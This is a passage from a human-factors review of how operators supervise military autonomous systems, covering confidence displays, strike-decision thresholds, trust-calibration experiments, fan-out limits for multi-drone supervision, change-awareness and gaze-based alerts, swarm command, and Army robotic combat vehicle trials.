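A designer can show the system's confidence by adding a single number, such as "60%", to the words "Avoiding radar" beside Aircraft 3. An operator with three other aircraft to watch can read it in a moment. The number also seems to help the operator judge when to rely on the software and when to doubt it, which appropriate trust requires.

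A percentage on a supervisor's display can show either reliability or confidence. Reliability is how often the system has been right, overall or in a certain kind of case. Confidence is the software's estimate of how likely it is to be right this time. A radar classifier could have been right in 90% of last month's cases and still give its latest answer a confidence of 55%. Confidence scores are well calibrated if about 80% of the detections scored at 80% prove correct, and likewise for every other score.

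### Ways to show doubt

Percentages are compact, but many people find them hard to interpret. Gardony et al. recommend frequencies, such as "1 out of 10", because viewers can count them, which especially helps people who are less comfortable with numbers. They also describe animations that show one possible outcome after another. For Aircraft 3, the map could cycle through several possible arrival times at the helicopter corridor.

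Phrases such as "highly confident" are quick to read, but an operator may not know where the designer drew the line between "highly" and "somewhat".

Designers can also show uncertainty in the symbol itself. An icon can fade or blur as confidence falls, or it can be divided in proportion to the likelihoods, such as 60% red for an air-defence radar and 40% blue for a ship. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness* describes a text label and a "dot+hover" design as options for a military map of targets that software has recognised. The "dot+hover" design presumably gives details when the user points at a target. A faded icon is hard to overlook, but few people could tell 60% from 70% by its faintness. Operators could read the exact figure from a separate percentage, but they would have to remember to look at it when busy.

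### When no reply means "unknown"

Canadian researchers compared some of these options for a device that helps infantry recognise friendly soldiers. The user points a rifle-mounted unit at a figure and sends a laser query, and a working transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the figure could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder, the same ambiguity that the watch team on the *Gettysburg* faced.

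The chance that an "unknown" is an enemy therefore depends on facts the soldier cannot see, such as whether friends' transponders work. Suppose a soldier queries 60 enemies and 40 friends. If 90% of the friends' transponders work, 60 enemies and 4 friends come up as "unknown", so 94% of the unknowns are enemies. If only half work, 20 friends come up as "unknown", and the share of enemies falls to 75%.

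*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises three experiments on simulated versions of such aids. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) published the work on reliability, and Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) published the work on display formats. Participants decided whether to shoot. The researchers measured each participant's general readiness to shoot and compared it with the best value, given how common enemies were and how serious each kind of mistake was.

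In the first experiment, participants who believed the aid was more reliable tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more tended to rely on it more. Belief in the aid's reliability was only weakly related to reliance on it, which fits Lee and See's account of trust as a link between the two. Participants were poor at estimating the aid's reliability from experience, but telling them the true figure led to appropriate trust and reliance.

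The second experiment varied how users activated the aid and the form of its feedback. These features affected trust but generally not reliance. A trust rating from a mock-up may therefore predict trust in the fielded device poorly, even if people use both in the same way.

The third experiment tested how to display reliability. When a graphic became dimmer and more degraded as reliability fell, participants were better at telling enemies from friends. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined reliability and identity in one symbol than when it showed them separately. Bryant reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so the results are more useful for choosing which designs to try than for estimating how much each would help.

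Telling people how reliable a system is does not always lead them to trust it appropriately. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), researchers told participants that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. Participants scored 37.0% on a difficult task without help and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. If the AI performed as described, they would have scored about 76% by accepting every answer.

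A single reliability figure can also hide the difference between false alarms and misses. Suppose an aid examines 1,000 objects on the seabed, 50 of them mines. It flags 45 of the mines and 95 harmless objects, so it is right 90% of the time. But only 32% of the objects it flags are mines, while more than 99% of those it doesn't flag are harmless. An operator needs both of these percentages, and the 90% figure provides neither. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* examines this question in mine detection by telling users about the aid's false-alarm rate as well as its reliability.

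### When a number should change the decision

How readily an operator should shoot depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and the same reasoning shows how the operator should use a confidence score. Suppose software has classed a track as hostile, and the operator must either strike it or hold fire. Let p be the probability that the track is a real threat, C(wrong strike) the harm done by striking something harmless, and C(missed threat) the harm done by leaving a real threat alone. This simple version assumes that correct decisions do no harm.

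A strike is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C(wrong strike). Holding fire is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C(missed threat). The two are equal when p reaches the threshold

p* = C(wrong strike) / (C(wrong strike) + C(missed threat))

The operator should strike only if the probability that the target is a threat is above a threshold, which depends on how bad a wrong strike is compared with a missed threat. If a wrong strike is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9.

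| Probability that the track is a threat | Expected cost of striking | Expected cost of holding fire |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 60% | 3.60 | 0.60 |

An operator can use the display correctly and still make the worse choice if its scores are miscalibrated. Someone who sees a score of 95% should strike, but if only 60% of tracks with that score are real, striking has an expected loss of 3.6, six times that of holding fire.

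An overconfident score also discourages checking. Suppose the operator can use a second sensor that is always right, but the delay adds a loss of 0.5. If the true probability of a correct identification is 95%, checking is not worthwhile, because striking at once has an expected loss of only 0.45. If it is 60%, striking at once has an expected loss of 3.6, so checking is much better, but an operator who believes a displayed score of 95% will skip the check.

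The threshold also helps in judging whether people rely on a system too little. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in experiments with a replica of a real targeting aid. The study found strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage. Explanations reduced the aversion. Greater collateral damage makes a wrong strike worse and so raises the threshold, which means people should be more reluctant to approve a strike whether a human or a machine recommends it. Their reluctance would be disuse only if it were greater for a machine's recommendation than for a human analyst's based on equally good evidence.

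### Ninety per cent and sixty per cent

The 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues varied explanations and confidence separately. About half the students also saw a label describing the software's confidence in its advice as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The experimenters had taught them that these labels meant 90% and 60%, and the advice was correct at about those rates. Each label appeared in about half the missions.

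The labels made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust, but students paid attention to them. When the software was labelled only "somewhat" confident, students rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its right advice, took longer and reported more workload. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′) did not differ significantly between the two labels. The labels changed how willing students were to agree with the software, and the resulting gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out.

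Tatasciore and colleagues had thought that a low-confidence label might prompt students to study the explanation when a mistake was most likely. If so, the explained display should have helped most in missions with that label, but they found no such pattern.

The students also had little to gain from the label. If all mistakes are equally serious, p* is 0.5, and both 90% and 60% are above it, so a student who knew only the label should have accepted the advice every time. The label could help only by changing how much contrary evidence a student needed before rejecting the advice.

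According to the signal-detection formulas, a student with a d′ of 2 who made the best use of the overall 75% reliability would decide correctly in 87.3% of missions. Making the best use of each label would raise this to 88.8%. An experiment of this size could easily miss a gain of 1.5 percentage points, so its result does not show that confidence information is useless in general.

An older experiment used much more informative labels. As Tatasciore and colleagues describe it, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice in flight. The aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% when it was low. These figures are on opposite sides of 50%, so pilots could use the confidence level alone to decide whether to accept the advice. Pilots who saw the confidence level accepted wrong advice less often than those who knew only the aid's overall reliability.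 Many reported rejecting all low-confidence advice, including the quarter that was right.

Other studies have found no benefit. Bartlett and McCarley showed participants pictures of blue and orange dots, with advice about which colour was more common. Stating the strength of the advice as a rating, a percentage or odds such as 39:1 did not help participants use it better. But graded alarms, which distinguish "potentially too high" from "too high", have done better than on-off alarms. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that participants in those alarm studies were also doing another task. A person with no time to check the advice may depend more on its stated confidence, in which case a busy supervisor would benefit more than the students in the studies that found no benefit.

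Research on civilian AI assistants has produced similar results. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites a finding that showing a model's confidence helps people calibrate their trust but is not enough to improve the decisions they make with it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, the confidence the AI displayed did not strongly predict whether people switched answers.

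Displayed confidence can also affect how sure people feel about their own judgement. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. A commander who asks whether an operator is sure may therefore mistake the software's confidence for a second opinion.

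### A misleading score in an F-16 simulator

The labels in the 2024 experiment were as accurate as the students had been told. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) examined what happens when the confidence score is wrong. Their 28 participants were 14 military pilots, averaging about 1,600 flight hours, and 14 people with little or no flying experience. Each flew a realistic F-16 simulator and used a tablet in the cockpit to direct four simulated uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. Software carried out the participants' orders to the aircraft, but the experimenters controlled the accuracy of the confidence score.

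Each of the four missions had five tracks, each either a real target or a decoy. The tablet combined the four aircraft's sensor data into a score from 0 to 100% for each track. Participants were to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack, and they could open each aircraft's data to check the score. If the score is calibrated, an 80% threshold suits a commander who considers a wrong strike four times as bad as a missed target, according to the threshold formula.

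The scores were right for all five tracks in one mission and wrong for all five in another. In a third, they were right for the first three tracks and wrong for the last two, and a fourth reversed that order. After each decision, a message told the participant whether the track had been real. Participants rated their trust during the mission on the five-point CONS scale.

Trust averaged 3.82 in the two missions that began with correct scores and 2.37 in the two that began with wrong ones. Participants also followed more of the recommendations and identified tracks more accurately in the missions that began with correct scores. The differences across the four missions were large, with a partial η² of 0.58 for compliance and 0.54 for accuracy.

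The drop in trust and compliance was appropriate because the advice had become worse, but the participants made more mistakes anyway. An operator who discovers that a score is unreliable still has to find out which tracks are real, and the sensor data behind the score was evidently not enough to compensate for the worse advice.

Scielzo and Lin conclude that accuracy early in a mission anchored trust for the rest of it. Trust did not differ significantly between the mission that went wrong at the end and the one with no errors, or between the mission that improved and the one that was wrong throughout. Each new mission seemed to reset trust. Hartzler and colleagues found that a poor start had a similar lasting effect. If the effect is real, operators could keep trusting a receiver that fails late in a search because it was accurate in the first hour.

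The evidence for anchoring is weaker than the evidence that accuracy affects trust. The mission that began well also had more right scores, three against two. The average for a whole mission mixes ratings from before and after the change, and only two tracks came after it. Comparing ratings after the fourth track with those before it would be a better test. The paper also has a table whose sequences of right and wrong scores differ from those in the text for two of the missions. The results fit the text better, because if the table were correct, trust would have stayed high in a mission where every score was wrong.

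Every participant saw a score, so the experiment cannot show whether pilots do better with a score than without one. It also reveals little about how pilots interpret intermediate values. When the system was accurate, a score above 80% always meant a real target, so the percentage worked as a yes-or-no answer.

Trust ratings during the mission did not correlate significantly with performance, but ratings on a questionnaire after each mission did, with correlations of 0.41 with accuracy and 0.48 with compliance. By then participants knew how well they had done, which may have influenced their answers.

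### Learning to correct the score

Software often produces overconfident scores. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites research showing that modern neural networks are often wrong when their confidence is high. An operator could in principle learn to discount such scores, as people do with an overconfident colleague.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people online. In each of 50 rounds, participants saw moving dots in different colours, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence score. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the result. The AI was scripted and each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence score meant. The AI was right half the time in every group.

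| Type of confidence score | Correct judgements, first 10 rounds | Correct judgements, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People adjusted well to an AI that was overconfident or underconfident. With the overconfident AI, they accepted 62% of wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. The reversed confidence score was much harder to use, and 44% of the group that saw it never learned how, compared with less than 15% of each of the other groups.

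Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a formula for how a person converts the AI's reported confidence, r, into a perceived probability, v, that it is right:

ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(r / (1 − r))

In this model, b is the person's baseline trust in the AI, and w is how strongly the person responds to its confidence score. Each surprising result changes both. For the overconfident AI, average b fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while w rose to nearly 3. These values imply that participants at first gave the AI an even chance of being right when it reported about 25% confidence, and by the end when it reported about 66%. The correct figure was 75%, so they had corrected most of their initial error.

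An operator in combat would have a harder time learning this. The operator of Aircraft 3 might see three radar warnings in a day and find out whether one of them was correct, while participants received 50 immediate results in about nine minutes. The score also separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a user who made the best use of it could have judged 97% correctly, and participants had no evidence of their own to weigh against it.

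### Right on average and wrong near the port

Calibrating the score before deployment is more dependable than expecting operators to correct it, but checking calibration only across all signals can miss serious errors. Suppose a receiver gives each of 1,000 signals a 95% chance of coming from an air-defence radar, and 950 of them do, so the score looks perfectly calibrated. But 900 of the signals came from open country, where 890 were from these radars, and 100 came from near ports, where only 60 were. An operator near a port who relies on the 95% score will be wrong 40% of the time.

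Calibration can also fail when the mix of objects changes. Suppose engineers calibrate a classifier in trials where half the tracks are threats. A score of 95% then means a threat is 19 times as likely as a harmless object to produce that evidence. If only one track in 20 is a threat, the probability of a threat given the same evidence is only 50%. Patriot crews faced a similar change in 2003, when most of the aircraft around them were friendly.

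Inflating an AI's confidence score could sometimes improve decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* cites a study in which people became more accurate when an AI appeared more confident than it was. This could happen when people reject too much good advice, as the Australian students did. But inflating scores would be a dangerous way to correct disuse in a weapon system, because with a threshold of 90%, showing a true 60% as 95% would change a decision to hold fire into a decision to strike.

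A safer design would show the system's record in similar conditions beside its confidence score, such as "95%. Near ports: right in 12 of the last 20." With only 20 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. That whole range is below 90%, so an operator with a 90% threshold would know not to strike on the score alone.

Neither the confidence score nor the record covers faults that the software cannot detect. If the identification friend or foe (IFF) system is down and the software does not detect this, it may still report high confidence, so a score cannot replace a separate indicator of sensor health.

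Keeping the record up to date is also difficult in war. If operators strike only tracks scored above 90%, they may later find out how many were real, but they will learn little about tracks scored at 70%. Exercises with known targets and decoys can supply the missing cases, as long as they include the ports, weather and jamming that the system will encounter in service.

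## Can a display help a supervisor keep track of many vehicles?

A confidence score displayed beside an aircraft helps only if the operator looks at it. When an operator supervises four aircraft, each gets about a quarter of the operator's attention at best, and less when headquarters is on the radio.

People can solve only one complex problem at a time. While the operator works on Aircraft 1, their knowledge of the other three goes out of date, and each time they return to one, they have to work out what has happened since. They can also overlook changes even on a fairly empty screen. *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events* describes an experiment with a naval combat display showing eight objects. On nearly a third of trials, participants needed two or more attempts to identify the object that had changed.

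### The fan-out formula

Researchers call the number of vehicles one person can handle "fan-out". The usual formula has two inputs. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can go unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to restore that level.

vehicles = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each search aircraft can fly unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one operator can handle at most 60/15 + 1 = 5 aircraft. After attending to the first, the operator spends 15 seconds on each of the other four and returns to the first just as its 60 seconds run out.

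If a new panel added four seconds of reading to each interaction, the limit would fall to 60/19 + 1, or about 4.2, and the supervisor could no longer manage five aircraft. The four-second increase is an assumption, since explanations slowed decisions in some experiments and sped them up in others. A display that cut interaction time to 12 seconds would raise the limit to six.

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), divide interaction time into four parts: checking all the robots to see which one needs help, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and entering a command. In their experience, entering the command is a minor part. A display that shows which aircraft needs help and what it was doing could therefore save more time than one that only makes commands faster to enter.

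Olsen and Wood also expect interaction time to grow with the number of robots, because the operator has more robots to check and more situations to remember. If adding the fifth aircraft raised interaction time from 15 to 18 seconds, the limit would fall to 4.3 aircraft, and the operator could no longer manage all five.

Neglect time depends partly on trust. In Olsen and Wood's simulations, people often stepped in before a robot needed help, in part because they did not trust it to get past small obstacles. An operator who trusts the aircraft too little will therefore manage fewer than the formula predicts, while one who trusts them too much may seem to manage more, but only by leaving some alone for longer than is safe.

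### Queues and unnoticed problems

The formula's limit assumes that the operator is busy every second and that the aircraft need help one at a time, but real problems can coincide. If each of four aircraft needs attention a fifth of the time, at random, then when one needs help there is a 49% chance that at least one of the others does too. Four aircraft would also keep the operator busy 80% of the time, or 96% with the extra four seconds of reading. Earlier studies found that performance suffers significantly when operators are busy more than 70% of the time.

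Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to the formula:

vehicles = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. If each search aircraft waits 5 seconds for the first reason and 10 seconds for the second, the limit falls from five aircraft to three (60/30 + 1).

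Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits by having 12 people supervise four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. Nine were officer cadets or serving officers. The aircraft flew themselves along planned routes, and participants changed the plans when threats or targets changed. Each person used one of four displays: a text table, a graphical timeline, a timeline with suggested schedule changes, or a timeline with management by exception, in which the computer armed or fired a weapon unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds.

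Most of the waiting came from problems the supervisor hadn't noticed. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for working on a problem and 35 seconds for queues. Cummings and Mitchell calculated that waiting reduced the number of aircraft one person could handle by between 36%, with management by exception, and 67%, depending on the display.

The display that suggested schedule changes highlighted periods when several aircraft would need attention at once. Unexpectedly, participants using it spent so long trying to perfect the schedule that they overlooked current problems. In the harder of two sessions, they left problems unnoticed for longer than participants using management by exception.

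These comparisons are tentative because they involved only three people per display. The researchers also took inactivity as a sign that a participant was unaware of a problem, so someone silently studying the map could count as unaware. The revised formula is rough because it counts the time an aircraft waits in a queue as operator time, even though the operator is then working on another aircraft whose interaction time the formula already includes. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit on how many aircraft a person can control, not a prediction. The result is more useful for comparing displays than for deciding how many operators to hire.

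### Finding one aircraft among seven

Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, tested whether pilots knew where their aircraft were, which is a narrower part of awareness. In an attack-helicopter simulator, five military helicopter pilots, averaging 2,265 helicopter flight hours, assigned 44 tasks to automated uncrewed aircraft. They began with one aircraft and gradually received more, up to seven. Eight times, they received a message to look at a particular aircraft, and an eye tracker recorded how long their gaze took to move from the message to the aircraft.

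| Uncrewed aircraft | Responses | Median time | Average time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.48 s | 0.74 s | 0.66 s |
| 3 | 7 | 0.80 s | 0.83 s | 0.23 s |
| 4 | 6 | 0.54 s | 0.68 s | 0.40 s |
| 6 | 16 | 0.75 s | 1.00 s | 0.75 s |
| 7 | 14 | 0.67 s | 0.96 s | 0.71 s |

Shillig and colleagues' data do not establish their conclusions that pilots lost track of positions once they had more than two aircraft and that this worsened as the number grew. No pairwise comparison was statistically significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.17. The median for four aircraft was close to the median for two. Response times varied more with six or seven aircraft than with three or four, but they varied almost as much with two as with six or seven. Shillig and colleagues attribute the variation with two aircraft to too little training.

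The experiment could also have missed a real decline. The aircraft arrived gradually, so pilots had the most practice by the time they had seven, and this may have hidden some of the extra difficulty.

A few tenths of a second would matter little to an operator with four minutes to prevent a conflict. The pilots' errors are more informative. The pilots sometimes looked at the wrong aircraft, often one they had just dealt with, before looking at the right one. An operator who made the same mistake when giving an order could redirect the wrong aircraft.

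Pilots in the test were also told which aircraft to look for, whereas most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment came from problems that participants had to notice for themselves.

### Lists of what has changed

One remedy is software that records changes. Smallman and St. John's *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* (2005) describes a list called CHEX (Change History Explicit). CHEX is the change list that outperformed instant replay in the naval experiments mentioned earlier. Each row gives a time, an aircraft and what changed, such as "14:20, Aircraft 3, left planned route". Selecting a row highlights the aircraft on the map, and selecting an aircraft highlights its rows.

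In the first experiment, students using an ordinary naval display correctly identified only 34% of the critical changes. When the map held 40 aircraft, students with CHEX identified changes 80% faster. A plain list helped just as much without red circles around the changed aircraft on the map. The circles all looked the same, so they could not show what had changed.

*Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) tested 35 people in five groups, each with a different display. Participants watched about 50 aircraft and were interrupted five times in each 15-minute scenario. Those with CHEX missed no changes and reported them 57% faster than those with no aid, who reported only about 60% of the changes. Participants with the instant replay kept using it throughout, about 30 times per scenario, although it slowed them down.

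These participants' main job was to watch for changes. *Supporting dynamic change detection* (2016) reports an experiment in which 51 students had other work too. They defended a simulated ship by classifying aircraft, judging how soon each hostile one would arrive and firing missiles, while also watching for harmless aircraft that turned hostile. Students with a version of CHEX missed 14.9% of these changes and students without it missed 13.2%, not a significant difference. But those with the list reported more mental load (7.2 out of 10, compared with 6.3) and let more aircraft hit the ship. They spent only about 2% of the time looking at the list.

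The list helped a different group of 39 students whose only task was to spot changes. Those who had it missed fewer changes, responded faster and reported less mental load.

The 2016 list was harder to use than the 2005 one. It recorded all 33 changes in each four-minute scenario, although only eight were critical, and it made no sound. The 2005 version listed only important changes and made a "pop" when it added one. These differences cannot be the whole explanation, because the same silent, crowded list helped students who had nothing else to do. A designer should probably leave routine turns out of the list for the operator of four aircraft and record only changes that might require a decision.

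### Returning after an interruption

An operator supervising four aircraft who has been on the radio for two minutes has to catch up on all of them at once. In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2006), Scott, Mercier and colleagues gave operators a timeline with an icon for each event. Clicking an icon showed the map as it had looked at the time of that event. A second version could also play back a chosen period at about ten times normal speed.

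Nine students supervised four simulated aircraft and left the room six times, for about two minutes each time. Those with either version of the timeline detected 90% of the events they had missed, compared with 75% for those without it, but they did not recover significantly faster. Scott and colleagues also report better decisions on simple problems, but the p-value was 0.102, just above the lenient threshold of 0.1 they had set. With about three people per display, the study could detect only very large effects.

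Several participants found the timeline cluttered. When deciding what to do, participants relied on the icons for threats and targets and made little use of those for the aircraft's own status. After complex changes, people who could only jump to an event seemed to recover faster than those who could also watch a replay. This may explain why replay did badly in the 2005 experiment, where people had to watch the whole interrupted period to find what had changed.

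Later evidence is more favourable. Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings (2014), in *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks*, tested an interactive timeline for a mission commander overseeing a team of uncrewed-aircraft operators. People given the timeline recovered from interruptions faster and more accurately.

### Alerts that depend on where the supervisor looks

A change list includes events that the operator watched happen. A system with an eye tracker can estimate which events the operator has seen and leave them out.

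*Fighter Cockpit Adaption to Online Situation Awareness Measurement* (Schwerd and Schulte, 2023) describes a system that stores each value a fighter pilot looks at on the display, such as a hostile aircraft's heading and distance. It alerts the pilot when the current value differs too much from the stored one. If a supervisor last looked at an aircraft before it turned, such a system would point out the new heading.

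In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) used a simpler rule. If a participant did not look at an important change within three seconds, the system showed a message, changed a colour or flashed a red box. The participants were 25 students, most of them in military training, who commanded simulated missions to protect a convoy. Three computer-simulated operators controlled three semi-autonomous aircraft that searched for missile sites. Each participant did one mission with the system's cues and one without, and left the displays twice in each mission to do other work.

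People scored significantly better with the cues (p = 0.013) on a measure that combined the convoy's survival, speed and the reporting of late strikes. But only those who did the mission without cues first improved with them. Those who had the cues first scored about the same both times.

Practice could produce this pattern. Suppose that the cues add ten points and that practice adds ten points to anyone's second mission. People who get the cues second will improve by 20 points, while people who get them first will score the same on both missions, because they lose the cues as they gain the practice. The average difference across both groups is therefore reasonable evidence that the cues helped, unless having them first changed how people worked afterwards.

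It is less clear how the cues helped. In interviews, 88% of participants said they had not noticed them. Jei and colleagues suggest that information can influence a person's decisions without their awareness. That explanation seems weak for a written message that an aircraft has been destroyed, and a few participants described reading such messages and reassigning aircraft in response. The cues did not significantly speed up the first decision after an interruption. The experiment needs repeating with separate groups, as Jei and colleagues recommend.

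The researchers also had to discard two participants' missions with cues because they could not calibrate the eye tracker. The tracker covered only the main map, although the commander had other large screens.

Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested the idea in real aircraft. During live air-combat manoeuvres, a simulated autopilot appeared to fly while pilots divided their attention between mission tasks and checking that it was flying safely. When an attention-calibration system was on, they performed their tasks better, reported more trust and had a lower workload.

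This result is encouraging because manoeuvring flight is a much harsher setting than a desk. But each pilot monitored only one aircraft, and higher trust is an improvement only if the autopilot is reliable. A stronger test would make the autopilot fail on some flights and measure whether the system helped pilots notice the failures sooner.

### Missed events and nuisance alerts

A gaze-based system needs a rule for how long to wait after a change before it alerts the operator. Suppose the operator looks at each aircraft once every 20 seconds and there are 40 changes an hour. With a three-second wait, the operator will not look in time at about 85% of the changes, so the system will give 34 alerts an hour, most of them for changes the operator was about to see anyway. A 15-second wait would cut the number to ten.

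A 15-second wait takes up little of the four minutes available in the conflict with the helicopters, but it would use up all the time a Patriot crew has to veto an automatic launch. The wait should therefore depend on how soon the operator must act, which the software can determine only if it can predict what the change will lead to.

Schwerd and Schulte tried their system with three German Air Force fighter pilots in a simulator. The pilots liked it overall, especially the markings on the map. They disliked alerts about things they were merely supposed to know, and wanted alerts only when they had to act. They also ignored alerts when they were busy. When pilots concentrated on one demanding task, they saw nothing else, so the system gave more alerts when they were least able to use them. Schwerd and Schulte suggest holding back minor alerts until the pilot finishes the task and interrupting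 more forcefully in critical cases.

In a few situations, pilots stopped monitoring a display because they expected to hear about anything important through spoken messages. Relying on the messages saves effort while the system works, but it becomes misuse if the eye tracker loses calibration or the software does not recognise a problem. The pilot then has no recent information from the display to use instead.

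Operators can also look at a change without noticing it. In the 2016 ship-defence experiment, when an aircraft turned hostile, students looked at it within 15 seconds almost 90% of the time, but they failed to respond to some of the aircraft they had looked at. Students with the change list made this mistake more often. A gaze-based system would have treated those changes as seen and given no alert. A warning of a serious conflict should stay on the screen until the operator deals with it, even if the eye tracker shows that they have looked at it.

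### One commander and a hundred robots

Alerts may help an operator keep up with four aircraft, but some military plans have one person supervising a swarm. A commander who spent 15 seconds on each of 100 robots would need 25 minutes in total.

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ran a five-year programme called OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics). Teams took swarms of ground and air robots to mock towns at military training sites and added vehicles with each exercise. According to Oregon State University, a commander chose a play and could make small adjustments to it, much as an IMPACT operator does. The software handled the individual vehicles.

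*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) concludes that one person can. Commanders worked shifts of up to three hours in earlier exercises, and researchers collected data over 12 shifts in the final one. The researchers estimated the commander's workload from five components, including mental effort, listening, speaking and physical activity, and commanders rated their own workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. The estimated workload frequently exceeded the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions, often in difficult conditions.

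This is strong evidence that one trained person can direct 100 real robots. It is consistent with the much lower limits from the fan-out formula, because that formula assumes that each vehicle works independently. If 100 robots carry out five plays, the commander supervises five plays instead of 100 separate robots.

The workload results are harder to interpret. The overload threshold may be too cautious, or the commanders may have coped by ignoring whatever was not urgent. Commanders who coped that way could finish a mission that went roughly to plan but miss an unexpected failure. Researchers could test for this by making one group of robots malfunction during a busy period and timing how long the commander takes to notice.

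A summary of 20 robots as "searching, on schedule" can hide one that is stuck or has wandered off. That is acceptable if another robot can take over its job. But if the stray robot is armed or close to friendly soldiers, the display needs to show it separately, even if the rest of the group is doing well.

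## Do the findings hold in live trials and at the speed of combat?

Apart from the swarm exercises and a few test flights, the evidence so far comes from people at desks and in simulators. In the field, vehicles break down, soldiers fire real ammunition and a mistake can kill someone. Those conditions could change how much people trust a system and how much of a display they have time to read, but few field trials have measured either.

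### Did the Army's crew display meet its target?

The US Army Research Laboratory aimed to raise a crew's comprehension of an uncrewed vehicle's "actions, intentions, goals, and general reasoning" by 25% before the end of September 2019. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2* (Perelman, Lakhmani and Wright, 2020) describes the plan. Soldiers in a crewed armoured vehicle would direct two robotic combat vehicles (armed, uncrewed ground vehicles). The laboratory's mock crew stations ran the Army's actual control software, while a computer simulated the vehicles and terrain.

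The researchers planned displays for choosing routes, sound and touch alerts, touch signals driven by a laser sensor, and guides for driving in formation. In a second report with the same title, Perelman, Wright and colleagues (2020) tested the two route displays on ten of the laboratory's civilian employees.

One display draws the route the vehicle will take. Software divides the map into squares three metres wide and gives each a penalty. Squares with obstacles are impassable, and squares near a possible bomb or radio jammer have a higher penalty than open ground. The software then searches for the path with the lowest total penalty. The older interface only drew a line from the start to the destination, so the crew could not see from it how the vehicle would get through a city block.

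Participants drew the route they expected the vehicle to follow, and the researchers measured the area between the drawing and the real route. This area averaged 6,866 squares (about 6 hectares) with the old interface and 1,195 squares (about 1 hectare) with the new one. By these averages, the error fell by 83%, which is far beyond the target. Perelman and colleagues report a 319% improvement, but an error cannot fall by more than 100%.

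The result is less impressive than it sounds because the new display showed participants the route they had to predict. Perelman and colleagues accept that the remaining error came from the drawing. The vehicle also never left the displayed route, so the test could not show whether a crew would understand an unplanned turn like Aircraft 3's.

The other display was a comparison chart, and its test of understanding was harder. Participants saw a route and had to work out whether the software had planned it around obstacles alone, jammers, bombs or all of these. The chart showed the route's score on each. Nine of the ten participants did better with the chart, but the average improvement was 15.9%, short of the target. Some of that gain could have come from practice, because everyone solved the same 44 problems first without the chart and then with it. Participants also found the chart's scale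 hard to understand, and the researchers later redesigned it.

Soldiers also tested the displays, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Researchers improve human-AI interaction for combat vehicles* (2020). In C4ISRNET's *Two US Army projects seek to improve comms between soldiers and AI* (2020), one of the researchers reported that soldiers became 60% better at predicting the vehicle's movements and 40% quicker at choosing between courses of action. Neither article gives the number of soldiers, the method, or any evidence that the quicker choices were good ones. These results give the Army a fair claim to have met its target for predicting where a vehicle will go, but the only test of goals and reasoning with published details fell short.

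### Trust during live gunnery

In the summer of 2020, soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, tested robotic combat vehicles for about a month. Roque, in *US Army soldiers wrap up first robotic combat vehicle experiment*, describes how they used two modified Bradley fighting vehicles to control four robotic vehicles built on the chassis of the M113 armoured personnel carrier. The Army planned to add the laboratory's displays in a later phase, so this trial cannot show whether those displays help.

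*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports the scores of four crews who each fired live ammunition in seven engagements. A crew needed 70 points out of 100 to qualify in an engagement. Three crews together qualified in 20 of their 21 engagements. The least experienced crew qualified in only three of seven, because it was slow to identify targets and then took too long to destroy them.

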